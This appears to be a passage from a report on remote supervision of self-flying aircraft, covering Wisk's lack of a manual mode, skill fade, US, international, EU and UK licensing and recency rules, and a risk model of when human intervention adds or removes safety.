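Wisk argues that leaving out manual control prevents people from taking over badly. Jonathan Lovegren, who leads its work on autonomy, told Aviation Week that the company doesn't expect supervisors to step in during an emergency and thinks that asking them to would add risk, because people are not good at going suddenly from a relaxed state to an intense task. If a critical system fails, the aircraft is supposed to start an automatic landing without waiting for anyone to respond.

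Having no manual mode fits Bainbridge's preference for automatic responses to failures that unfold within seconds. It also saves a company the cost of maintaining a skill its supervisors would hardly ever use, and it removes the risk that they will have to land an aircraft by hand when out of practice.

But other skills would probably have faded more than hand-eye skills. The 747 pilots whom Casner and colleagues tested had more serious trouble with navigation and misleading instruments than with flying by hand, and removing the stick would do little to prevent those problems. Wisk says that automating frequent and urgent tasks leaves people free for "complex, low-frequency tasks", but those are the tasks that supervisors are likely to forget how to do.

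Wisk could argue that losing these skills matters little as long as the aircraft can always land safely by itself. This argument works well for a failed motor, which the aircraft can detect and has a planned response to, but less well for a problem the aircraft doesn't detect. If a passenger collapses ten minutes into a flight, for example, the aircraft is still working perfectly, so someone has to decide whether to land at the nearest pad or continue to one beside a hospital. Boeing includes medical emergencies among the events its system must handle, and gives other staff the job of helping passengers, but choosing where to land still requires judgement about a situation the supervisor may never have faced.

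A landing site with an unreported obstruction, or a sensor with wrong but plausible readings, would cause a similar problem. The aircraft might carry out a bad plan, and no automatic landing would start because the software would detect no failure. A supervisor could be most valuable in these cases, but they are also the hardest to notice.

Lovegren's description is in some tension with Boeing's concept. Lovegren doesn't expect the supervisor to help in an emergency, while Boeing's concept makes the supervisor responsible for the flight's safety and lets them override the aircraft's emergency procedures. An override could save an aircraft that has chosen a blocked landing site, but it could also let a supervisor who is out of practice cancel a good landing. If Wisk keeps the override, it needs to train supervisors when to use it. Removing it would prevent some of those mistakes, but supervisors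 could no longer correct the software's errors.

A company might compromise by restricting what the supervisor can override. For example, the supervisor could choose another landing site within reach, but could not cancel a landing after a critical failure. This would make the decision narrower and easier to practise, but would offer little protection if the software miscalculated which sites were within reach.

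Wisk's published work on the role deals mainly with overload. In one round of tests, supervisors handled instructions from several controllers while managing multiple aircraft, and Wisk's *Optimizing Human-System Interaction* calls managing workload a particular challenge of supervising several aircraft. Yet Lovegren says that supervisors will do "very little" when everything is working, and that this is necessary if they are to look after five or ten aircraft. Tests of busy supervisors can help Wisk limit the number of aircraft each one handles, but it would also need unannounced retention tests after months of ordinary shifts to find out whether their judgement fades.

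## Licensing, recency and checking rules for remote pilots and supervisors

A company could run retention tests like these, but regulators usually require less. In the United States, people who fly small commercial drones take one written test and then an online course every two years, and nobody has to watch them handle an emergency. For larger and more automated drones, the FAA has proposed dropping the individual certificate and making companies responsible for their staff's competence.

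### Small drones under Part 107

Part 107 contains the main US rules for commercial drones weighing less than 55 pounds. The person flying must hold a remote pilot certificate or be directly supervised by someone who does. Most newcomers earn the certificate by passing a 60-question multiple-choice test on subjects such as regulations, airspace and weather. Remote pilots don't need a medical certificate, but they must not fly if they know they have a condition that would make it unsafe.

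Part 107 does not require a flying test. DroneXL's *New FAA Drone Rules Part 108 Explained* (2025) quotes the FAA's reasoning that many Part 107 operators are hobbyists and individuals who might not know the regulations, so the knowledge test focuses on that risk. The FAA also says that these small drones rely heavily on hand flying, but Part 107 does not test that skill.

Flying beyond visual line of sight, or flying several drones at once, requires a waiver from Part 107, though the FAA can also approve operations in other ways. Mondaq's *FAA Moves To Activate Section 927 Waiver Authority* (2026) describes a newer route, which lets the FAA waive any of its regulations if the operation would not adversely affect safety or would be as safe as under the regulation. In principle, the FAA could use such approvals to match training to the job, for example by requiring quarterly emergency drills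 from a company whose supervisors each watch 20 drones but not from a farmer who flies one.

The disadvantage is that every operation needs its own approval. Pilot Institute's *Part 108 Explained* gives the example of a pipeline operator managing 20 separate waivers. Case-by-case approval also makes it hard to define a qualified supervisor, because two people doing similar work may have met different conditions.

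### What the proposed Part 108 would require

Part 108 would replace many of these individual approvals. The FAA published its proposal on 7 August 2025. Ryan reports that the White House's regulatory office has been reviewing the final version since 10 July 2026. The FAA must by law issue it by 7 December. The final personnel rules may differ from those in the proposal.

The FAA's proposal covers drones of up to 1,320 pounds flying no higher than 400 feet. According to DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025), they could not carry people. The proposal would not cover Wisk's air taxi, Reliable Robotics' Caravan or the imagined CARGO7. But it is relevant to remote supervision generally because the FAA wrote it for aircraft that mostly fly themselves.

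The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* describes two jobs. The *operations supervisor* is a manager with overall responsibility for safety, security and staff training. Despite the titles, the *flight coordinator* does the work of a remote supervisor, overseeing the aircraft directly and intervening if necessary.

Neither would need an FAA certificate or, according to DroneXL, an FAA medical certificate. A flight coordinator would need five hours of supervised experience on the specific make and model, then at least five hours on it every 12 months. Companies with riskier operations would also need a training programme, which the FAA would review.

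The accounts differ on which companies would need a flight coordinator. The FAA's fact sheet lists both jobs under the riskier operations, which need an operating certificate. NAAA, which represents the US agricultural aviation industry, reads the proposal as requiring both jobs for lower-risk operations too. DroneXL says a flight coordinator would be necessary only if the manufacturer's operating instructions called for one. If DroneXL is right, the FAA could accept a drone that flies with nobody watching it.

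The manufacturer's instructions would also set the number of aircraft per flight coordinator, although the FAA says it would evaluate proposals to fly multiple drones case by case. The manufacturer knows its system best, but it has a reason to favour a high number, because that makes its drones cheaper to operate. The FAA would need to look closely at the evidence behind the number. A simulation showing that supervisors had a comfortable workload with 20 drones would be little evidence that they would notice a frozen position display on one of them.

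According to the FAA, as quoted by DroneXL, flight coordinators could use buttons, knobs or touchscreens to change an aircraft's speed, altitude or heading, but could not fly it by hand. This is close to commanding an autopilot, so cognitive skills would matter much more than hand-eye skills.

### What five hours a year can show

The five-hour minimum measures time on duty, which is a poor guide to experience with failures. If events that need intervention happen once per 10,000 aircraft-hours, a flight coordinator who watches one drone for five hours has a 0.05% chance of seeing such an event. With 20 drones, the chance is about 1%. A full-time supervisor would meet the minimum in the first shift of the year and could keep meeting it for decades without handling a lost link.

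The minimum would be more useful for part-time staff, since it would prevent someone from returning after two years away without recent experience of the display. But someone who completed five hours in January would still be qualified to supervise alone in December.

The proposed duty limits have a similar weakness, because they weren't designed around monotony. According to Pilot Institute, staff could work up to 14 hours a day and 50 hours a week, with ten hours of continuous rest in every 24 and at least one day off a week. These limits should help with tiredness, but in Hart's low-workload experiment, attention fell during the first three hours of a four-hour session. A company worried about attention would also need to limit how long someone watches the screen without a break or a change of task.

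### International, European and British rules

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, takes a more traditional approach. Since November 2022, its licensing standards have included a remote pilot licence, intended for international flights. Applicants must be at least 18, demonstrate knowledge and skill, and hold a Class 3 medical assessment, as air traffic controllers must. The country that issues the licence decides how much recent experience the holder must have. ICAO's standards take effect through national law, so the details can vary.

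Under the European Union's main drone regulation, 2019/947, most flights beyond visual line of sight fall into the "specific" category, the middle of three risk levels. The operator usually assesses the risks and applies for an authorisation, which sets out the competence its remote pilots need. The regulation also lists minimum competencies, including emergency procedures, management of the flight path and automation, problem solving, situational awareness, workload management and handovers. These match a remote supervisor's job much more closely than a test of airspace rules does. But the list has no timetable for checking them, so a weak authorisation could leave long gaps between checks.

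Carrying passengers without a pilot on board would fall into the "certified" category, which requires a certified aircraft, a certified operator and, where applicable, a licensed remote pilot. The detailed operating rules the EU adopted for air taxis in 2024 are for aircraft with a pilot on board, so they don't specify what someone supervising three pilotless air taxis would need to know.

The United Kingdom kept the EU's drone regulation after Brexit and has since amended it. Its Civil Aviation Authority has introduced remote pilot competence levels that become more demanding as operations move from flights within visual line of sight (VLOS) to flights beyond it. The older General VLOS Certificate requires a theory exam and a practical flight test and lasts five years.

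| Rules | Licence or certificate | Medical certificate | Initial test | Recency requirement | Recurrent check | 1:N supervision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US Part 107 | Remote pilot certificate | None | Written test | None | Online training every 24 months | Needs a waiver |
| US Part 108, as proposed | None for the flight coordinator | None | No FAA test; five supervised hours | Five hours in 12 months | Depends on the company's training programme | Manufacturer sets the ratio; FAA evaluates it |
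| ICAO | Remote pilot licence | Class 3 | Knowledge and skill | Each country decides | Each country decides | Not covered by the licence |
| EU, specific category | Depends on the authorisation | No general requirement | Depends on the authorisation | Depends on the authorisation | Depends on the authorisation | Depends on the authorisation |
| EU, certified category | Licence where applicable | Not set in the 2019 regulation | Not set in the 2019 regulation | Not set in the 2019 regulation | Not set in the 2019 regulation | Not set in the 2019 regulation |
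| UK General VLOS Certificate | Certificate | None | Theory exam and flight test | Depends on the operator's procedures | Renewal every five years | Needs specific authorisation |

### Should supervisors be licensed pilots?

Daleo reports in *Pilots Concern Part 108 Drone Proposal* that pilots represented by the Air Line Pilots Association, the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association and other groups fear Part 108 would increase the risk to crewed aircraft. Much of the public argument has been about right of way, but this also bears on what a supervisor should know.

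Under the proposal, a drone would have priority over a crewed aircraft that is not broadcasting its position electronically. The drone would still have to give way around airports, in the controlled airspace at busier ones, and over the most densely populated areas. Ray (2026) reports in *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule* that many commenters thought these varying rules would cause confusion. Software would normally apply them, but a supervisor who doesn't know them can't tell when the software has applied the wrong one.

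This is a good reason to require airspace knowledge, but not necessarily a pilot's licence. A written test could cover the same rules without any flying, as Part 107's test does for the airspace that small drones use.

The case for a licence is stronger when it rests on judgement. A pilot who has had to turn back from worsening weather may recognise the danger earlier than someone who has only read about it. But flying experience doesn't replace practice at the particular task. The 747 pilots in the NASA simulator averaged nearly 18,000 hours and still made serious errors when navigating without the flight computer.

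A licence can also protect a supervisor who resists commercial pressure. Suppose the wind is rising and a manager wants 20 delivery drones to keep flying. A licensed supervisor can point out that they could lose their licence, and with it the chance to do the same job elsewhere. A flight coordinator whose only qualification comes from the employer has less protection.

The FAA instead proposes what it calls a corporate responsibility model, in which the company must ensure that its staff are qualified. This has some advantages, because many dangerous mistakes come from the organisation. Taking away the Nogales pilot's licence, for example, would not have fixed the consoles that kept locking up. But regulators have no obvious reason to choose between company and individual accountability, since airlines and their pilots both hold certificates.

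The FAA's main argument against certificates is that automation has reduced the pilot's role. DroneXL quotes it saying that the industry increasingly relies on technology "rather than human interaction or intervention to ensure safe flight". A drone's supervisor needs little skill if that is true of the drone, but according to the fact sheet, flight coordinators are expected to intervene when safety requires it. Bainbridge argued that intervening less often makes each intervention harder, because people get less practice.

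Cost is a better argument. Under the usual US rules, a commercial pilot needs about 250 hours of flying, which would cost $50,000 at an illustrative $200 an hour. Much of that money pays for time spent controlling an aircraft by hand. In the same 250 hours, a trainee could complete 750 simulator exercises of 20 minutes each, practising lost links, bad reroutes and conflicting instruments. For an aircraft with no manual mode, the simulator exercises look like much better preparation.

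*Part 108*, by the drone pilot training company Drone U, recommends authorising organisations instead of certificating each pilot, with credentials specific to each role. It also recommends that pilots or supervisors keep the authority to override the automation manually when conditions deteriorate. These recommendations could conflict if "manual override" means steering by hand, because supervisors would then need hand-eye skills and regular practice, which would strengthen the case for a flying test. A credential for the role could be enough if overriding only means choosing a different landing site.

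A regulator could license supervisors without requiring an ordinary pilot's licence or any flying, by testing them in a simulator of the system they will use. A company knows its own aircraft best, but it loses a worker whenever it fails someone on the test, so an outside examiner would be useful even if the company did all the training.

### Comparisons of pilots and non-pilots

Most direct comparisons of pilots and non-pilots involve aircraft that people steer. Schreiber and colleagues (2002), working for the US Air Force, trained people with different amounts of flying experience on a Predator simulation. Those with suitable experience generally learned the basic manoeuvres and landings faster than non-pilots. This result supports hiring pilots to fly a Predator by stick, but it is much weaker evidence about who should choose a diversion for an aircraft that lands itself.

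Military accident rates can't settle the question either. The US Army has used enlisted operators who are not pilots, while the Air Force long relied on trained pilots for its Predators. But the Army's Shadow landed automatically and Predator pilots landed by hand, so differences between the aircraft could easily hide any effect of pilot training. Wisk's tests of its own controls with pilots and non-pilots would be more relevant, but they are unpublished.

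In a fair comparison, pilots and non-pilots would train on the same system to the same standard, then face unannounced faults several months later. If 80% of pilots and 60% of non-pilots handled a fault correctly, the study would need about 80 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Researchers would also need to record how long each group took to train. If non-pilots could match pilots after another 20 hours in the simulator, requiring those hours would be cheaper than requiring a pilot's licence.

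### Legal intervals and forgetting

The legal intervals look long given what researchers know about forgetting. The retention curves discussed earlier start with 90% of supervisors competent and fall to between 54% and 66% after 12 months without practice. After 24 months, the interval for Part 107's online training, the range is 20% to 61%. Extended to five years, the life of the British certificate, the exponential curve gives about 8% and the power curve about 55%.

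A shorter interval would help only if people practised the right skills. Part 107's recurrent training refreshes knowledge, so a pilot could remember the lost-link rules and still respond too slowly when a link is lost. Under Part 108, five uneventful hours would satisfy the recency requirement. The EU's competencies include emergency procedures, but how often they are checked depends on each authorisation.

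The proposed Part 108 also treats skills inconsistently. Pilot Institute reports that people who handle or load packages would need training every 24 months on recognising hazardous materials. It lists no comparable interval at which flight coordinators must show they can handle an emergency, although a company's own training programme could include one.

Conventional aviation ties recency more closely to the task. To carry passengers, a US pilot must generally have made three take-offs and landings in the past 90 days. ICAO's standards also require airlines to check their pilots' competence, including emergency procedures, twice a year. A regulator could similarly require supervisors to have recent experience of their own tasks, though a landing requirement would be pointless for those who never land an aircraft by hand.

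The reports required under Part 108 could help a regulator choose those tasks. Companies would have to report flight hours, unplanned landings, losses of control or communication, and malfunctions that send a drone into an unauthorised area. If lost links turned out to be common and forced landings rare, supervisors would need fewer drills for lost links than for forced landings, because they would get more practice with lost links at work.

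A rule could require supervisors to have handled each of the rare events in a simulator within the past 90 days, with some of the faults unannounced. Practising nine procedures four times a year, at 20 minutes each, would take 12 hours, or just over 1% of a 1,000-hour working year. At that interval, the retention curves suggest that 76% to 80% of supervisors would still be competent just before their next practice, or about 97% if the initial training had been good enough for 99% to pass.

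## Models and flight data on whether human intervention adds safety

Even a supervisor who passes every check can make flying more dangerous, because a command that would save a failing aircraft may wreck a healthy one. Whether supervisors prevent accidents overall depends on how often they save failing aircraft and how often they wreck healthy ones.

### When a supervisor lowers the risk

The answer depends on four quantities:

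- a: how often, per flight hour, the autonomy fails in a way that would destroy the aircraft if nobody intervened
- r: the chance that the supervisor rescues the aircraft after such a failure
- u: how often, per flight hour, the supervisor intervenes when the aircraft would have been fine
- h: the chance that one of these unneeded interventions destroys the aircraft

The loss rate is a without a supervisor and a × (1 − r) + u × h with one, so the supervisor lowers the risk only if a × r is greater than u × h. The table shows this calculation for two aircraft, using invented figures.

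| | Less reliable aircraft | More reliable aircraft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous failures (a) | 1 in 1 million hours | 1 in 10 million hours |
| Chance of rescue (r) | 30% | 10% |
| Unneeded interventions (u) | 1 in 10,000 hours | 1 in 10,000 hours |
| Chance that one causes a loss (h) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Losses per 10 million hours without a supervisor | 10 | 1 |
| Aircraft the supervisor saves | 3 | 0.1 |
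| Aircraft the supervisor destroys | 1 | 1 |
| Losses per 10 million hours with a supervisor | 8 | 1.9 |

The more reliable aircraft is much safer than the less reliable one even with a supervisor, but removing the supervisor would cut its losses by almost half. The lower rescue rate reflects lost practice and less frequent checking, but it isn't the main reason the supervisor now adds risk. At the original rate of 30%, the supervisor would save 0.3 aircraft and still destroy one. Rescuing every failing aircraft would only offset that loss.

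The example may be too pessimistic in assuming that u stays the same, since a better aircraft should give people fewer reasons to interfere. But boredom may also lead them to interfere, as Hart's four-hour simulation suggested.

### Restricting the supervisor to safer commands

A company can lower h by removing the commands that do the most damage when someone misuses them. Suppose the supervisor of the more reliable aircraft can send it to another approved landing site or cancel an emergency landing that it has started by itself. The next table splits the same invented totals, over a billion flight hours, between these two commands.

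| Command | Unneeded uses | Chance that each causes a loss | Aircraft destroyed | Aircraft saved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Divert to another approved site | 90,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.9 | 6 |
| Cancel an emergency landing | 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 100 | 4 |
| Both | 100,000 | About 1 in 1,000 | 100.9 | 10 |

The company would lose 100 aircraft with no supervisor and about 191 with a supervisor who has both commands. If it removed the supervisor's power to cancel a landing, the supervisor would rescue fewer aircraft, but total losses would fall to about 95, slightly fewer than with no supervisor.

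Commands that seem safe can have side effects. Airline pilots learn to abandon an unstable approach and climb away, a manoeuvre called a go-around. PARC/CAST, a working group of US regulators and aviation organisations, reported in 2013 that pilots did this on only 3% of unstable approaches. About 98% of those go-arounds exceeded a limit, such as the maximum speed for the flaps. The other 97% of unstable approaches ended in safe landings, and only about one in ten of those exceeded a limit.

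These data suggest that people perform a safety manoeuvre untidily if they seldom use it. They don't show that landing was the better choice, because go-arounds are meant to prevent crashes too rare to appear in such data. A diversion that the aircraft flies by itself should be tidier, but it could still use up battery or lead into worse weather.

### What airline crews deal with on normal flights

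PARC/CAST used trained observers' reports from 9,155 normal airline flights worldwide. Equipment malfunctions posed a threat on 20% of flights, and bad weather on almost 60%. Only one flight in ten followed the plan the crew had originally entered in the flight computer. The group concluded that pilots frequently reduce risks and that the aviation system relies on them to do so.

The 20% figure can't show how often a self-flying aircraft would need human help, because designers of crewed aircraft leave some problems to the crew. For example, some of the holding patterns stored in flight computers are wrong, and pilots are supposed to check them against other information. The designers of an aircraft with no pilot would have to correct the data or automate the check. If an air taxi had malfunctions as often as an airliner, a supervisor who accepted four flights an hour would see nearly one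 malfunction an hour, so the software would have to handle almost all of them.

The group's review of serious events comes a little closer to measuring r. Malfunctions were a factor in about four of the 26 accidents and more than half of the 20 major incidents. So of about 15 serious events with a malfunction, at least 11 ended without an accident. But some of those 11 might have ended that way whatever the crew did, and the crews were on board with controls in front of them.

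In *Exploring Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, Holbrook (2019) used the 20% figure in a thought experiment. Jets made 244 million departures between 2007 and 2016 and had 388 accidents. If human error contributed to 80% of the accidents, it contributed to about 310. If crews managed a malfunction on 20% of the flights without accidents, they did so on about 48.8 million flights, or roughly 157,000 for every accident involving human error.

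Most of those malfunctions would not have caused a crash, though, and the result depends on the share that would have, which nobody knows. If one in 10,000 would have destroyed the aircraft without a pilot, crews prevented about 4,900 accidents, far more than the 310. If only one in a million would have, they prevented about 49. The break-even share, at which they prevented 310, is one in 157,000.

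The 310 accidents don't measure u × h either, because they include cases where pilots failed to act and mistakes in routine flying, which a self-flying aircraft would handle without a person. The thought experiment shows that accident counts leave out most of what pilots do, but it doesn't show whether pilots add safety overall.

### Why accident counts miss human saves

*Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues, 2019) argues that aviation safety data have a gap. Investigators study in detail the flights that went wrong, but hardly anyone records what crews did on the flights that went well. Military planners in the Second World War had a similar gap in their data. They wanted to add armour where returning aircraft had the most bullet holes, until the statistician Abraham Wald realised that aircraft hit elsewhere hadn't come back,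 so those places needed the armour.

Pilots and controllers seldom report the problems they resolve, because they regard adapting to problems as part of the job. Safety databases also have detailed codes for errors but few for recoveries. If a system has one fatal accident per ten million flights, a safety improvement can take up to six years to show up in accident counts, by which time thousands of other things have changed.

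The gap matters when companies argue for removing people. Uber wrote in 2016 that operators would want full autonomy as quickly as possible because it would be safest, and noted that pilot error was a leading cause of deaths. Holbrook and colleagues reply that this argument assumes people make flying less safe. They call any estimate of an autonomous system's safety "incomplete and inherently suspect" if it ignores what people contribute. ALPA, a pilots' union with an interest in the matter, also stresses in *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024) that pilots' routine saves often go unnoticed.

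The NASA researchers also tried to find saves in flight data. They used an algorithm to analyze 1,000 flights, half of which were going too fast at 1,000 feet, and identify the conditions that tended to come before the excess speed. They then looked for flights that had the same conditions but were not too fast at 1,000 feet. On one, the pilot had reset the target speed, and on another the pilot had slowed the descent.

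A company with self-flying aircraft could rerun the software in simulation without the supervisor's command to see what the aircraft would have done. The company could then sort most interventions into rescues and unneeded ones. This would work least well for failures the engineers hadn't foreseen, since the simulation might not reproduce them.

### Interventions that caused accidents

In December 1994, a turboprop crashed at Raleigh-Durham, North Carolina, killing 15 passengers and two crew. A light came on to show that a recovery function was active, and investigators concluded that the pilot mistook this for an engine failure and responded badly. Afterwards, American and European aerospace industry associations studied accidents in which a crew mishandled an engine problem that should have been harmless. AIA/AECMA's *Propulsion System Malfunction Plus Inappropriate Crew Response* (1998)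 counted about three such accidents a year in passenger and cargo service, plus two a year on training flights where crews were practising for engine failures.

Engines had become much more reliable over the previous 20 years, but the rate of these accidents per departure had stayed about the same. The associations inferred that crews had become more likely to respond wrongly to engine problems. For example, if engines fail a fifth as often and the accident rate doesn't change, each failure must be five times as likely to end in an accident. They noted that many pilots now had little or no experience of real engine failures. Few other sets of flight data fit Bainbridge's argument so directly.

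However, the evidence for this trend is weaker than it looks, because the engine reliability graph shows how often crews shut down jet engines in flight, while the accidents also involved turboprops. Problems that confuse crews, such as loud bangs and vibration, may also not have declined as quickly as shutdowns.

Engines and training have also changed since 1998. According to an FAA document, engine and aircraft manufacturers later analyzed the most severe events from 2001 to 2012, with a check against events up to 2016. They still found problems with how crews responded to malfunctions, and with how crews operated engines that were working properly, particularly outside the major US airlines.

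None of this gives a value for h, because nobody counted the unneeded interventions that did no harm. If crews needlessly throttled back or shut down 3,000 engines a year and three aircraft crashed as a result, h would be 1 in 1,000. If they did so 300 times a year, with the same three crashes, h would be 1 in 100.

### The European study of reduced crews

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one airline pilot fly alone in cruise while the other sleeps. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) assessed this idea for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*. Their project included interviews, a large survey of pilots and two simulator experiments. They concluded that nobody can currently show that the arrangement would be as safe as keeping two pilots at the controls.

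The sleeping pilot, like a remote supervisor, may have to deal with a sudden problem on a flight they haven't been following. Earlier research suggests grogginess after waking can last up to 35 minutes. In one experiment, crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not one pilot had just been resting. But few crews took part, and the resting pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire started. Crews also said it was hard to work as a team again after an interrupted rest.

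Pilots in the same experiment also had difficulty staying awake alone. Eighty percent of crews reported high levels of fatigue, and several pilots thought they had briefly nodded off.

One of the study's main concerns was the lack of a second pilot to check decisions. During a simulated medical emergency, one pilot flying alone chose the wrong diversion airport, and the crew corrected this only after the other pilot returned. A company could likewise have a second supervisor confirm any command that isn't urgent. In the invented example, a colleague who stopped half of the harmful interventions would halve h, but waiting for the colleague would lower r whenever the failing aircraft had little time left.

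AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* says EASA has paused its work on new rules. AIN's *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research* (2025) reports that the agency wants more research and new technology before it recommends flying large airliners with a single pilot.

These results don't show whether a self-flying aircraft needs a supervisor. The study compared two pilots with one in aircraft that need a pilot, not one supervisor with none. An airliner is in danger if the only pilot awake falls ill, whereas a self-flying aircraft should carry on to its destination if its remote supervisor does. The study also found only that equal safety hadn't been demonstrated, which doesn't mean reduced crews are less safe, especially since the manufacturers hadn't given the researchers details of their backup systems.

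### Do the supervisor and the software fail independently?

A company might estimate how often the software and its supervisor will both fail by multiplying the software's failure rate by the share of faults that supervisors miss in tests. This estimate is valid only if the software's actual failures are no harder for a person to handle than the test faults. Often they will be harder, because the same cause can affect both the software and the supervisor.

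False satellite signals, for example, are among the malfunctions that Rutten and colleagues describe as hardest to detect, because no alarm sounds. The aircraft would fly the wrong course while appearing to its supervisor to be on the right one. Similarly, an electrical fault could disable both the flight computer and the command link. A storm could cause trouble for three aircraft at once, leaving their supervisor less time for each.

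An FAA review of how crews respond to malfunctions covers the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. In both, a faulty sensor triggered the software that pushed the nose down. The sensor also set off misleading cockpit warnings, so the crew had to diagnose the problem using displays affected by the fault.

Shared causes also make r fall as the software improves, even if the supervisor's skills don't change. Suppose half of the autonomy's dangerous failures are visible to the supervisor, who rescues 50% of the aircraft in those cases. The other half involve bad data that mislead both the software and the supervisor, and the supervisor rescues only 2% of those aircraft. r is then 26%. If engineers eliminate 90% of the visible failures, most of the remaining failures are the misleading kind, and r drops to about 6%. A company that measured its supervisors' rescue rate on an early version of the aircraft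 could therefore badly overestimate the rate for a later version.

But people can also succeed where software fails. On a Malaysia Airlines 777 near Perth in 2005, a software flaw let data from a sensor already known to be faulty reach the flight computer and autopilot. PARC/CAST lists this among the cases where crews had no suitable checklist and relied on their knowledge and skill. Unlike a remote supervisor, though, those pilots could feel how the aircraft was moving. To have a similar advantage, a remote supervisor needs information that doesn't pass through the aircraft's software, such as a position from ground radar.

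### The case for keeping a person able to intervene

Automatic backups mostly protect against failures that somebody anticipated. Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj (2023), in *The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation*, examined 14 airline accidents in which the crew prevented the worst outcome. They expect aircraft to keep needing people to handle hidden software faults, unforeseen failures, and too many simultaneous alerts from closely connected systems. Some PARC/CAST interviewees also worried that failures with no checklist were becoming more common as aircraft systems became more integrated.

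In 2009, after birds disabled both engines of US Airways flight 1549, the captain ditched in the Hudson River rather than try to reach an airport. Investigators concluded that this gave the best chance of a survivable accident. Automatic protection against flying too slowly also helped, so the outcome depended on both the captain and the automation.

Sarter and colleagues chose accidents that crews had handled well, so their cases show that crews can rescue a flight but not how often they do. In every case, the pilots were also on board. A remote supervisor might also think of landing on a river, but could do it only if the designers had provided a command for it.

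Shared failures give another reason to keep a person involved. Suppose an update leaves 60 aircraft with a flaw that will crash each one the first time it encounters heavy icing. Someone who grounds the fleet after the first crash may save the other 59. The inequality misses this benefit because it treats each failure separately. But a fleet manager could ground the aircraft without having the power to override them in flight, and grounding aircraft that haven't taken off does almost no harm if it turns out to be unnecessary.

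An in-flight override is most useful when a person knows something that the aircraft doesn't, such as that a lorry is blocking the runway.

### The case for automatic backups and no override

The alternative to human intervention is a separate backup, such as a simple computer with its own sensors and power supply that lands the aircraft if the main software malfunctions. Engineers can test the backup thousands of times, boredom doesn't affect its performance, and it works when the command link is down. Even the European study, which emphasised the value of a second pilot, assumed that reduced-crew aircraft would fly collision avoidance manoeuvres and emergency descents automatically.

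A good backup also leaves fewer failures for the supervisor to handle. Suppose it handles 90% of the dangerous failures in the earlier example of the two commands. A supervisor who can only divert the aircraft would then save 0.6 aircraft per billion hours instead of 6 but still destroy 0.9, so even this restricted supervisor would add risk. Removing the override would also deny a hacker or a malicious employee one way to crash the aircraft.

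However, a backup can also act when it shouldn't, so it has to pass the same test as the supervisor. Automation made a similar mistake when it shut down the Navy helicopter's engine in mid-air. A backup may also be less independent than it seems. If it relies on the same satellite signals or the same faulty map as the main software, both could fail together. Two teams of engineers might also overlook the same hazard.

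Removing the override makes the most sense for failures that the aircraft can detect itself. For other failures, a company could let supervisors add information, such as marking a landing site as blocked, and leave the aircraft to choose among the remaining sites. A mistaken report would then rule out only one site instead of cancelling the landing. This is probably better than either a full override or none, provided that the aircraft always has at least one remaining site within reach.

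### Which quantities are unknown

No one has published reliable values of a, r, u or h for a large fleet of self-flying aircraft. Of these, u would be the easiest to measure, because at the rate in the example, a company that flies three million hours a year would see about 300 unneeded interventions a year. Rerunning them in simulation would show how many came close to causing a loss, which would give a rough estimate of h.

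Using accidents to measure the overall effect would take much longer. Suppose a company compared a fleet with the full override to one with no override, and the true loss rates were 1.9 and 1 per ten million hours. Each fleet would need to fly about 280 million hours for a good chance of detecting the difference. At three million hours a year, that would take over 90 years, and the software would change many times before then.

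Companies can estimate r sooner by staging faults without warning, but only for faults that engineers know how to stage. These tests can't measure how often a supervisor would rescue an aircraft from a failure nobody had imagined, and such failures are the main reason for keeping the override.
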